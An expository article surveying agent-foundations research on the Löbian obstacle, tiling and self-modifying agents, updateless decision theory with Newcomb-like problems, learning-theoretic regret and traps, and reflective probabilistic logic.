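# Recasting the Löbian Obstacle, Vingean Reflection and Newcomb-like Problems in Learning Theory

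## The original problems and the vocabulary of learning theory

Vingean reflection is the problem of reasoning reliably about an agent whose particular actions one cannot predict because it is smarter than oneself. Newcomb-like problems are decision problems whose outcomes depend on a prediction of what the agent will do. Between 2013 and 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, approached both mainly through mathematical logic and philosophical decision theory. From about 2016, Vanessa Kosoy, Alex Appel and others recast them as questions about what an agent can learn about an unknown environment and how much it loses while learning.

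### Trusting a smarter successor

In this literature, a successor is an agent that another agent builds, or becomes by changing its own program. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, thought it likely that people would build a generally intelligent system that would then create or become a superintelligent one, rather than specify the superintelligent system directly. The safety of the superintelligent system would then depend on how well the first system reasons about its successors.

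An agent cannot check its successor by working out what the successor would do in every situation, because an agent able to do that would already know all the successor's choices, and the successor would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict smarter-than-human agents. Trust has to come from a more abstract argument. The LessWrong wiki's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Kasparov, but they had good grounds to expect strong play aimed at winning because they knew how it searched the tree of possible games. Soares and Fallenstein compare a "smart" military drone with an artificial general running a whole war. Existing verification methods could show that the drone obeys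 its rules of engagement, but the general would be harder to verify because much of its value would lie in strategies that nobody had thought of.

Researchers also ask whether an agent's properties "tile". A property tiles if the agent does not want to drop it from its later versions or successors. Goals are the usual example: an agent that wants some outcome should build successors that want it too, and those successors should do the same. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) still frame the problem as finding the conditions under which agents maintain their properties over time.

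MIRI's early models were agents that act on formal proofs. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* explains that ordinary expected utility maximization does not reflect the Vingean principle, whereas a proof can establish something about all of a successor's actions without listing them. Fallenstein and Soares did not expect real systems to run entirely on proofs, but they considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

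Proof has a difficulty of its own, which goes back to a theorem that Martin Löb formulated in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic, which is enough for T to express statements about its own proofs. Write □P for "P has a proof in T", and read the sign ⊢ as "proves". Löb's theorem is then:

> If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

If T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T already proves P. T also proves this fact about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P.

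The theorem is surprising because □P → P seems to mean only that T's proofs of P are reliable. To see why it is so strong, suppose T proves it, and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system then proves that T has no proof of P. This is equivalent to saying that adding not-P to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this strength can do that only if it is inconsistent. Hence not-P contradicts T, so T proves P.

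So T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T already proves P. An agent that reasons in T therefore cannot accept in advance, as a general rule, that whatever its successor proves in T is true. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it blocks the argument that Soares and Fallenstein want an agent to be able to make: "My successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so my successor's reasoning is sound."

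### Acting under prediction

If an agent is a program, it may deal with others who have read its code or run a copy of it. Soares and Fallenstein expected practical agents to face parties who act on imperfect but well-informed predictions of them. The standard theories of rational choice disagree about what an agent should do in such cases. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected outcome conditional on its being chosen, so a correlation between act and outcome counts even if the act does not cause the outcome.

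Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to a forum post by Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In its later form the agent does not choose an act at all. It chooses a policy, a rule that gives its action for every possible history of observations, and it picks the policy it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

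> EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E),

where E runs over the possible courses of events, U(E) is the utility of each, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E on the supposition that it implements f. The agent finds the f with the highest value once, and afterwards only looks up what f prescribes for the input it has received.

Four puzzles separate the theories. In **Newcomb's problem**, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969, the agent can take either an opaque box B alone or both B and a transparent box A, which holds \$1,000. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has put \$1,000,000 in B if it predicted that the agent would take only B, and nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) calculate the expected payoffs in *Functional Decision Theory*. The agent's expected payoff is 0.99 × \$1,000,000 = \$990,000 conditional on taking only B, and 0.01 × \$1,001,000 +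 0.99 × \$1,000 = \$11,000 conditional on taking both. Evidential theory therefore recommends taking only B. Causal theory recommends taking both, since the money is already in B or not, and A adds \$1,000 in either case. Updateless theory recommends taking only B, because it compares the two policies and treats the prediction as depending on which one the agent has.

The **transparent Newcomb problem** uses the same boxes and sums, but the agent can see into B. The predictor has filled B if it expected the agent to take only B on seeing both boxes full. If both are full, causal and evidential decision theory now agree on taking both, because \$1,001,000 is more than \$1,000,000 and the agent already knows what B contains. The updateless agent still takes only B, because before any observation, the policy "take only B if it is full, otherwise take both" is worth \$990,010 on average, compared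 with \$11,000 for always taking both.

Many philosophers find that last verdict absurd. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees \$1,000 more, even though nearly everyone who irrationally leaves A behind ends up a millionaire. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that causal and evidential agents would themselves commit to taking one box if they knew about the game in advance, and that it must then be rational to behave as if one had committed. The two sides agree about who gets rich, but disagree about whether to judge the choice given the agent's situation or the policy that helped to put the agent there.

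**Counterfactual mugging** shows more plainly how an updateless agent can lose money. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the problem with an honest and unerring predictor, Omega, that tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for \$100. On heads, it pays the agent \$10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the \$100 on tails. The coin has come up tails, and the game will never recur. An agent following causal or evidential theory refuses, because paying now brings it nothing. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × \$10,000 − 0.5 × \$100 = \$4,950, while refusing had an expected value of zero.

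A reader of Nesov's post objected by proposing "No-mega", who gives \$10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy only if 4,950 × (1 − p) exceeds 10,000 × p, which means p must be below about 0.33. Whether an updateless agent should pay therefore depends on the probabilities it held at the start, and a defender of updatelessness has to explain why the agent should act on those.

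In **XOR blackmail** the agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it \$1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends a letter asking for \$1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. The agent receives the letter. Evidential theory recommends paying, because among recipients of the letter those who pay have no termites and those who refuse have them. Causal theory recommends refusing, because paying does not affect whether there are termites. Updateless theory also recommends refusing. With a 1% chance of termites, a policy of refusing costs \$10,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs \$10,990, because the agent receives the letter and pays whenever there are no termites.

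| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Transparent Newcomb, B full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | refuse | refuse | pay |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | refuse | pay | refuse |

These puzzles also bear on successors. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential agents refuse Omega's request, though beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing to it. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself before the next game of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that an agent using causal decision theory would choose to stop using it in future dilemmas, which means, in the terms used earlier, that the theory does not tile.

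Updateless theory lacked an account of M. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that nobody had fully defined the theory mathematically before her work with Appel. To determine M(f, E), the agent must judge what a predictor would have done if the agent's algorithm had returned something else. Soares and Fallenstein listed this as an open problem. They pointed out that if a copy of the agent changes its behaviour along with the agent, it is unclear whether the same algorithm in a different programming language counts as a copy, or whether a program that agrees with the agent 98% of the time does.

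### Learning an unknown environment

In all four puzzles the agent knows the rules from the start, including the predictor's accuracy, whereas in learning theory the agent starts without knowing what kind of environment it is in. Soares and Fallenstein describe the basic interaction as a loop, in the form Marcus Hutter gave it in 2000. On every turn the agent receives an observation and produces an action, which affects what the environment does next. A reward computed from the observations measures how well the agent is doing. A policy is still a rule from histories to actions, but it may now choose at random. An environment, written μ, is a rule that specifies the probability of each next observation, given everything that has happened so far.

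Let the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on lie between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets the weight of each later step, and the value of a policy π in the environment μ is

> V(π, μ) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The factor 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average, so the value also lies between 0 and 1. The first ten steps carry about 9.6% of the total weight when γ = 0.99 and about 1% when γ = 0.999. Theorists usually state guarantees for γ approaching 1, where the agent becomes more patient and the weight of any fixed number of early steps approaches 0.

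The standard toy case is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4, but the agent does not know which is which. Its hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the environment that it considers, consists of "left is better" and "right is better". Its prior is the probability it gives each hypothesis before it starts, say 1/2. If the agent pulls the left arm and wins, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "left is better" to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3. A second win on the left raises it to 4/5.

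Regret measures what ignorance costs. It is the value of the best policy for the true environment, had the agent known that environment from the start, minus the value of the policy the agent actually follows:

> Regret(π, μ) = max over π′ of V(π′, μ) − V(π, μ).

A policy of always pulling left has zero regret if left is better. If right is better, its regret is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and raising γ does not reduce it. An agent can instead alternate until it has pulled each arm 100 times, then stay with the arm that has won more often. The 100 pulls of the worse arm lose it 40 units of expected reward, whichever arm is worse. Averaged over the agent's future, this loss is about 0.036 for γ = 0.999, 0.004 for γ = 0.9999 and 0.0004 for γ = 0.99999. The chance of settling on the wrong arm is below one in a thousand. If the trial period also lengthens slowly as γ rises, both this chance and the total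 regret tend to zero.

A hypothesis class is learnable if there is a policy for each γ, chosen without knowing which hypothesis is true, such that regret tends to zero under every hypothesis in the class as γ approaches 1. The order of the quantifiers matters because each hypothesis taken alone trivially has a policy with zero regret, while learnability requires a single policy for each γ to work for all of them.

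Such a guarantee covers only the environments in the class. The problem is realizable if the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, and non-realizable otherwise. Kosoy told Filan that virtually all theoretical research on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, had assumed realizability. When the assumption holds, theorems show that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to what actually happens. When it fails, there is generally no guarantee, and the agent can fail even in very simple environments. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads with a fixed probability of either 0.3 or 0.7, and gives each a prior of one half, while the coin strictly alternates, starting with heads. After the first heads, the agent puts the chance of another at 0.58. The coin then lands tails, which returns the agent to its prior, and the cycle repeats. The agent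 never learns the pattern, because no mixture of its two hypotheses describes it. Kosoy and Appel built infra-Bayesianism, a framework whose hypotheses may leave part of the environment undescribed, to obtain guarantees in non-realizable cases.

Realizability does not make a class learnable, though. Suppose an agent must press button A or button B on its first step, and nothing it does afterwards has any effect. In environment μ_A, pressing A yields a reward of 1 on every step and pressing B yields 0; in μ_B the rewards are swapped. The hypothesis class contains only these two environments, and the true environment is one of them. If the agent presses A with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in μ_A and p in μ_B. These add up to 1, so every policy has a regret of at least one half in at least one of the environments, whatever the value of γ, and the class is not learnable.

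The wrong button is a trap, which means that pressing it irreversibly lowers the agent's future reward. When the agent pulls the wrong arm of the bandit, it loses 0.4 once and learns something it can use. When it presses the wrong button, it learns which environment it is in, but too late to benefit. Waiting before pressing would not help, because nothing the agent observes in the meantime distinguishes the two environments.

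A Bayesian agent can still choose a button by maximizing expected value under its prior. If it gives μ_A a probability of 0.9, it presses A and expects an average reward of 0.9. This choice is optimal under its prior, but if μ_B is the true environment, the agent gets no reward. The class is unlearnable because the loss is permanent, not because the agent starts out ignorant. If the agent could switch buttons at any time, it could press A, see whether the reward comes, and move to B if it does not. Its regret would then be at most 1 − γ, which tends to zero as γ tends to 1.

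## Proof-based agents and the Löbian obstacle, 2013–2015

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied an agent that builds agents much like itself. The agent has a goal and reasons in a formal system T. It performs an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, meaning that the action will achieve the goal or at least change nothing important.

### Deriving the obstacle

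Suppose agent A is deciding whether to build agent B, which has the same goal, the same system T and the same rule about acting. A can read B's program and see that B never moves without a proof. Writing □ for "T proves", as before, A can therefore establish:

> (1) T ⊢ for every action b: if B does b, then □(b is safe).

Under its own rule, A may build B only if it can establish something slightly different:

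> (2) T ⊢ for every action b: if B does b, then b is safe.

Line (1) is about what B has proved, and line (2) is about what will happen in the world. To get from one to the other, A needs a third line:

> (3) T ⊢ for every action b: □(b is safe) → b is safe.

Anyone who believes T's theorems will accept (3). But by Löb's theorem, T proves "if b is provably safe, then b is safe" only when T already proves that b is safe. If A could prove (3), it could therefore prove that every action open to B is safe, including the disastrous ones. If T also proves that one of them is unsafe, T is inconsistent.

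A can check any proof that B shows it, but it cannot vouch in advance for proofs it has not seen, and these are the ones that matter if B is to be smarter than A.

The same difficulty appears when expected utility replaces a fixed goal. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) gave their agent a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests improvements. A verifier carries out a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof in T that the suggestion's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. (Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for a self-improving program, works in much the same way.) Suppose this agent considers replacing itself with a new version of the same design, and can prove that the new fallback is no worse than the old one. It must still show that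 the new version will do at least as well as the new fallback, which requires trusting the new version's verifier and so brings back (3).

If T is ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, the proof fails and the agent cannot justify even an obviously harmless rewrite. If the designers instead add (3) to T as an axiom, then by Löb's theorem T proves the absurd result that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which makes the new fallback the worst possible policy.

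The 2017 forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the situation to a game. A program X answers whether it wants chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. A program that says yes to chocolate and accepts no successors wins, but it can never improve. One that accepts only exact copies of itself also wins, but it rejects a copy with a single comment changed. The natural design is a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, proves that Y wins.

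This program wins but rejects itself. *Working through a small tiling result* traces the failure to Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proved that X is a winner. PA would then prove that everything X accepts is a winner, that is, □(Y wins) → (Y wins) for every Y. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, PA would prove that Y wins, but it also proves that Y loses, so PA would be inconsistent.

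### Trust that runs out

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be a system that the designers believe, such as ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way. Suppose agent A reasons in T₂, agent B in T₁ and agent C in T₀.

A can approve B because it knows that B acts only on proofs in T₁, and T₂ has an axiom stating that those proofs are reliable. This covers all of B's actions, including the construction of C. B can approve C in the same way, using the axiom in T₁ about T₀. The chain ends with C, which can act on its own proofs but cannot approve a fourth agent that reasons in T₀, even an exact copy of itself, because T₀ would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

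Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent starting at T₇ gets seven rewrites. Starting at a higher finite index allows more rewrites, but still a finite number. Logicians can define a system T_ω that justifies trust in every Tₙ with a finite index, but an agent using T_ω has to give its successor some particular Tₙ, which again allows only finitely many rewrites. The number is also finite at every higher level, because no sequence of such indices can decrease forever.

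The successors also become weaker at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player always eventually wins. PA proves this for each height of hydra separately, but it does not prove the single statement that covers all heights. PA with an added axiom that its theorems are true does prove that statement. So an agent one level down may be unable to solve problems that its builder could solve, even though the goal is to build a smarter successor.

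### Repairs and their prices

One possible repair is to call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable, but this looser rule excludes nothing. The definition guarantees that if T proves an action acceptable, then the action is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, even those it cannot prove safe.

Another approach is for each system to trust the next in an infinite sequence. The first agent uses a system S₀ whose axioms assert that S₁ is sound, the axioms of S₁ assert that S₂ is sound, and so on. No system directly asserts its own soundness, and the successors do not get weaker because all the systems contain the same base theory. However, the systems all have the same structure, so S₀ can prove that adding 1 to every index turns any proof in S₀ into a proof in S₁. S₀ can therefore prove that S₁ proves everything S₀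 does. Since S₀ also has an axiom stating that S₁'s theorems are true, it proves its own soundness and is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this step by attaching a condition to each axiom. With PA as the base theory, the axiom in Sₙ states that Sₙ₊₁ can be trusted if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a set theory much stronger than PA. PA can prove this condition for each n separately by checking that number, but it cannot prove the condition for all n at once, since this would amount to proving ZF consistent. The trick of adding 1 to every index therefore no longer works, and the agents can keep building successors forever without their theories becoming weaker than the base theory. However, S₀ can still prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n. It therefore proves that some n violates the condition, and so that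 ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

Their other main repair, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified natural number. The resulting system, T_κ, has this axiom for every statement φ(κ):

> If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Each agent acts only if it can prove that nothing bad will happen during the next κ steps. If B follows this rule, A can infer from the axiom that nothing bad will happen during the κ − 1 steps after B takes over. Together with the step in which A builds B, this covers κ steps, so A may build B. B can approve an identical C by the same argument, so the chain of successors need not end.

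Löb's theorem does not apply here because the axiom asserts a different statement from the one T_κ proves. The two are the same if the statement does not mention κ, but the axiom then helps only if κ > 0, which T_κ cannot prove. An induction shows that the axioms hold for every value of κ, so the system is consistent. If κ is 0, the new axiom requires nothing. If all the axioms hold when κ is n, then everything T_κ proves is true when κ is n, which is what the new axiom asserts when κ is n + 1.

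An outside observer can conclude that the chain is safe for any finite number of steps, but the agents cannot, because each has proved safety only for κ steps and does not know what κ is. It is also unclear what κ would represent to a real agent, or what it would mean for the agent to believe axioms about it.

Fallenstein and Soares found another approach more promising. It uses an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true things. Each theory proves that the next is reliable on claims that a finite stretch of events could refute, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world". Comparisons of long-run reward can also take this form. With discounting, the total reward still to come after a distant date is small, so "this plan is worth at least as much as the fallback" breaks up into infinitely many checks over finite periods. An agent can then justify an endless series of rewrites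 without believing anything false. However, it cannot generally trust its successor's proofs of other kinds of claim, such as that some computation will eventually halt. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) adapted a proof about tiling to causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, and simplified the conditions the proof needed.

An agent can also avoid the obstacle by applying one test to actions in the outside world and another to changes in its own program. It accepts an outside action if the action provably achieves the goal, and a change to itself if the change leaves both tests in place. But an agent barred from some internal change could build an external machine to make it. A new processor is also hard to classify, because it is outside the agent before installation and inside it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that treat themselves as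 part of the world, and such agents have no sharp boundary on which to base the two tests.

### Putting things off for ever

So far the trouble has been too little trust. The procrastination paradox shows what happens with too much. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants someone to press a certain button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face exactly the same choice at the next step. Suppose it fully trusts its later self, and reasons like this:

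1. If I wait, my next version will either press the button or wait too.
2. It will wait only if it has a proof that waiting is as good as pressing.
3. Whatever it proves is true, so in that case, too, the button will get pressed eventually.
4. Waiting is therefore as good as pressing now, and I may wait.

Every later version is in the same position and reaches the same conclusion, so no version ever presses the button. Each agent's argument depends on the next agent's proof. In the formal version, pressing has a utility of 1, waiting is defined to have the utility of whatever the next version does, and the fallback is to press. Step 3 uses line (3) of the earlier derivation.

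An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot take step 3. It finds no proof that waiting is good enough, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Their restricted form of trust meets this condition. No finite stretch of waiting refutes "someone will eventually press the button", so one theory's trust in the next does not cover that claim.

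In January 2015 MIRI released *Vingean Reflection*, in which the same two researchers reviewed the work on proof-based agents. They asked for reasoning that stays reliable even about far more intelligent future versions of an agent, and wanted theoretical work to focus on formal models that respect the Vingean principle. Each repair above respects that principle, since A proves things about all of B's actions at once. But in each repair the successor is at most about as strong a reasoner as its builder, apart from the extra axioms that make the trust possible.

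### Where Löb's theorem helps

Löb's theorem can also lead programs to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each follows the rule "cooperate if T proves that the other cooperates, otherwise defect". Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If T proves P, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. T can carry out this argument, so T proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem T proves P. The programs find the proof and cooperate. As long as T's theorems are true, T never proves that a defecting program cooperates, so no program can exploit the rule.

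The theorem helps here because the two programs act on proofs, so a proof of P makes P true. A proof that an action is safe does not make it safe, so cooperation between programs does not remove the obstacle for an agent that wants to trust its successor's judgements about the outside world.

In the chocolate game, though, the same device partly works. Let X say yes to chocolate, and accept a program Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. X accepts itself, because it trivially accepts only what it accepts. It also wins if PA's theorems are true, because any program that a successor accepts is one that X would have accepted, and so says yes to chocolate. X even accepts a differently written program X′ with the same rule. Suppose PA proves that X accepts everything X′ accepts. If X′ accepts some program Z, PA proves that Z accepts only what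 X′ accepts, and therefore only what X accepts, so X accepts Z as well. The claim that X accepts everything X′ accepts is thus true if PA proves it, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. But X rejects a successor that applies the rule with a system stronger than PA, since this successor might accept programs that PA cannot prove meet the rule's conditions.

This kind of self-trust is also fragile. In one example, each agent in an infinite sequence can quit, continue or explode. Quitting gives a modest payoff, and continuing gives a higher one unless a later agent explodes. Each agent works down a fixed list of claims of the form "this action yields at least that payoff", looking for a proof of each in PA, and takes the action in the first claim it proves. If every agent's list starts with the claim that continuing yields the higher payoff, and PA can prove that every list starts this way,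 then a Löbian argument like the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that all the agents continue.

Now suppose one agent's list begins with a claim about exploding. The agent will never find a proof of that claim, so it will not explode. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent PA would prove every claim, including this one. The preceding agent therefore cannot rule out an explosion, and it quits. The change affects only the order in which the later agent looks for proofs, and neither the agents' goals nor their actual behaviour makes the later agent dangerous.

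### The objection that proof is the problem

Fallenstein and Soares answered the objection that no sensible AI would demand a proof before acting, so the obstacle applies only to an odd design. They replied that the informal argument for putting off pressing the button involves no proofs and requires only enough trust in a later self. A system that Paul Christiano and colleagues had built on probabilities, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, still allowed the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Fallenstein and Soares also expected a self-improving AI to use something like formal logic whenever it needed very high confidence in a property of its successor's code, even if logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world.

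This is a good reply about excessive trust but a weaker one about insufficient trust, because the button story does not show that an agent without proofs would be unable to approve a harmless rewrite. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not prove that such agents tile.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff kept proofs rather than simply switching to probabilities because an untrusted component can mislead a probabilistic agent by withholding evidence. A valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns, so an untrusted component that suggests proofs can at worst withhold a useful one. Probabilistic conclusions, however, can change with new evidence. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least \$20 on average, and someone offers \$50 if a fair coin lands heads and \$10 if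 it lands tails. The agent takes the bet because it is worth \$30 on average. If the coin has already landed tails and the untrusted component withholds that result, the agent accepts a bet it should refuse. The post announcing their paper listed decision rules for probabilistic agents and for agents with limited computing power among the problems the paper left open.

The post also explained why testing was not enough. The chance of a catastrophe should not grow with each self-modification, but testing leaves some independent chance of failure every time. A billion rewrites, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. A proof depends on its axioms, and if these are true, further proofs from the same axioms add no new risk of this kind.

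Commenters on the post doubted that only proof could achieve this. One pointed out that if the chances of failure at successive rewrites were 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they would add up to less than 2%, however many rewrites there were. Another asked what would make the chances shrink like that. A graduate student in machine learning doubted that an AI needed to prove its modifications safe, or that it could, and said that learning algorithms modify themselves all the time. He suggested using martingales, a tool from probability theory, to relate the failures at different steps.

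Fallenstein spelled out how this might work, using a number between 0 and 1 to measure the quality of the AI, with 0 meaning an irreversible catastrophe. If the expected quality at the next step is never lower than the present quality, an AI that starts at 0.9 has at least a 90% chance of never reaching 0. She thought this mostly restated the problem, since it gave no way to ensure that expected quality does not fall. The student replied that the restatement was useful because it suggested rules for action, such as taking a risk only when the agent expects to learn enough from it to reduce later risks. Yudkowsky could not see where the statistical guarantees would come from, since a change of circumstances would invalidate the results of ordinary tests.

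Other sceptics objected that people change their mental habits without running into Löb's theorem. The reply was that people do not know exactly when they will come to believe something, so the theorem has no precise system to apply to, and that this ignorance is no basis for editing a mind safely. One critic also thought AI had so many possible designs that work on a single formal model was unlikely to be relevant. Yudkowsky answered that ideas carry over between designs. He compared the work to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is a long way from building Deep Blue, he argued, but someone who cannot give one does not understand the problem.

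These answers justify studying proof-based agents as a starting point, but they do not establish that a practical AI would meet the obstacle. Yudkowsky himself wrote that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. However, Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in program verification and large language models makes it worth reconsidering self-modifying systems, provided every modification comes with a proof.

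### Four demands on a solution

The work on proof-based agents yields four demands against which one can check any later restatement of the problem.

1. **Assurance before acting.** The agent must have good grounds for trusting a successor before it builds it or hands over control. Proof-based agents satisfy this by construction, since they do nothing without a proof.

2. **Trust in an equal or stronger reasoner.** The agent must be able to approve a successor that reasons at least as well as it does, without predicting its particular actions. The chain from T₂ to T₀ fails here.

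3. **Goals preserved along an unbounded chain.** Every later successor must keep the original goal, however many there are, and the risk of losing it must not build up from one to the next. They must also pursue the goal: the agents in the procrastination paradox all want someone to press the button, and none of them does.

4. **No reliance on trial and error.** The grounds for trust must not come from building successors and seeing which ones fail, because a single failure may be irreversible. Even extensive tests beforehand are not enough for Soares and Fallenstein, who want a formal understanding of why a system should go on behaving well outside the tests. They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which an evolutionary algorithm had the task of designing an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio and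 picked up the signals of nearby computers, a solution it could not have found on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

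## Probability in place of proof, 2013–2016

Löb's theorem stops a proof-based agent from trusting its successor's proofs in general. In 2013, researchers associated with MIRI asked whether an agent that assigns probabilities to statements, instead of proving them, would face the same restriction.

### Löb's theorem without certainty

Suppose a formal system assigns a probability P(Q) to each sentence Q and can prove things about these probabilities. The natural counterpart of Löb's theorem would be that the system proves Q whenever it proves "if P(Q) is at least 0.9, then Q is true".

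Stuart Armstrong found a counterexample that applies to any reasonable system of this kind. Let Q be the statement 1 = 2. The system refutes Q, so it can prove that P(not-Q) is at least 0.99. Since the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can also prove that P(Q) is at most 0.01, and therefore that "P(Q) is at least 0.9" is false. A conditional with a false condition counts as true, so the system proves "if P(Q) is at least 0.9, then Q" even though it refutes Q.

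This argument does not work in an ordinary system T, because T would have to prove that it has no proof of 1 = 2, which amounts to proving its own consistency.

Armstrong also identified where the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails for probabilities. The proof relies on the fact that whenever T proves Q, T also proves that it proves Q. The corresponding step for probabilities is slightly weaker. If P(Q) is at least 0.9, the system can be almost certain only that P(Q) is at least 0.9 − b, where b can be arbitrarily small but not zero. The rest of the proof works only if b is zero.

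This removes one reason to think that an agent cannot trust an equal. But it does not produce an agent that trusts its equals, because Armstrong assumed a system with suitable beliefs about its own probabilities, and nobody had one that a computer could run.

### Self-knowledge with a small error

The system Armstrong had in mind came out of a MIRI workshop and was the work of Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented their result as a "loophole" in a theorem of Alfred Tarski. Tarski had shown that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, since it could then express the liar's sentence, "this sentence is false". Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability.

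They begin with a theory such as ZFC and add a symbol for P to its language, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. P has to be coherent, which means that P(φ) is the share of possible models of the theory, under some fixed weighting, in which φ holds. Ideally P would also describe itself exactly:

> a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1, for all rational numbers a and b.

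*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why no P can do this. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, then P assigns probability 1 to that fact, which is G itself, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, then P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is less than 1, and by the "only if P is right" half of the principle, P(G) is less than 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

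Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only one direction. Their reflection principle is:

> If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), illustrates the reflection principle with the sentence "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The only consistent probability for this sentence is exactly 0.3. A system that obeys the principle is certain that the probability it assigns lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, or within any narrower interval around 0.3. It avoids the paradox because it remains uncertain whether that probability is slightly below 0.3, and gives this a 30% chance.

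To show that such a P exists, the proof maps each coherent P to the set of coherent distributions that assign probability 1 to every true interval statement about P. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some P belongs to its own set and therefore satisfies the principle.

The proof gives no way to compute this P, and Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would not be resolved until someone had a computable version and had shown a self-modifying agent using it. The system also has a limitation much like the original one. It is accurate about each of its own probabilities, but assigning probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the reflection principle leads to a contradiction.

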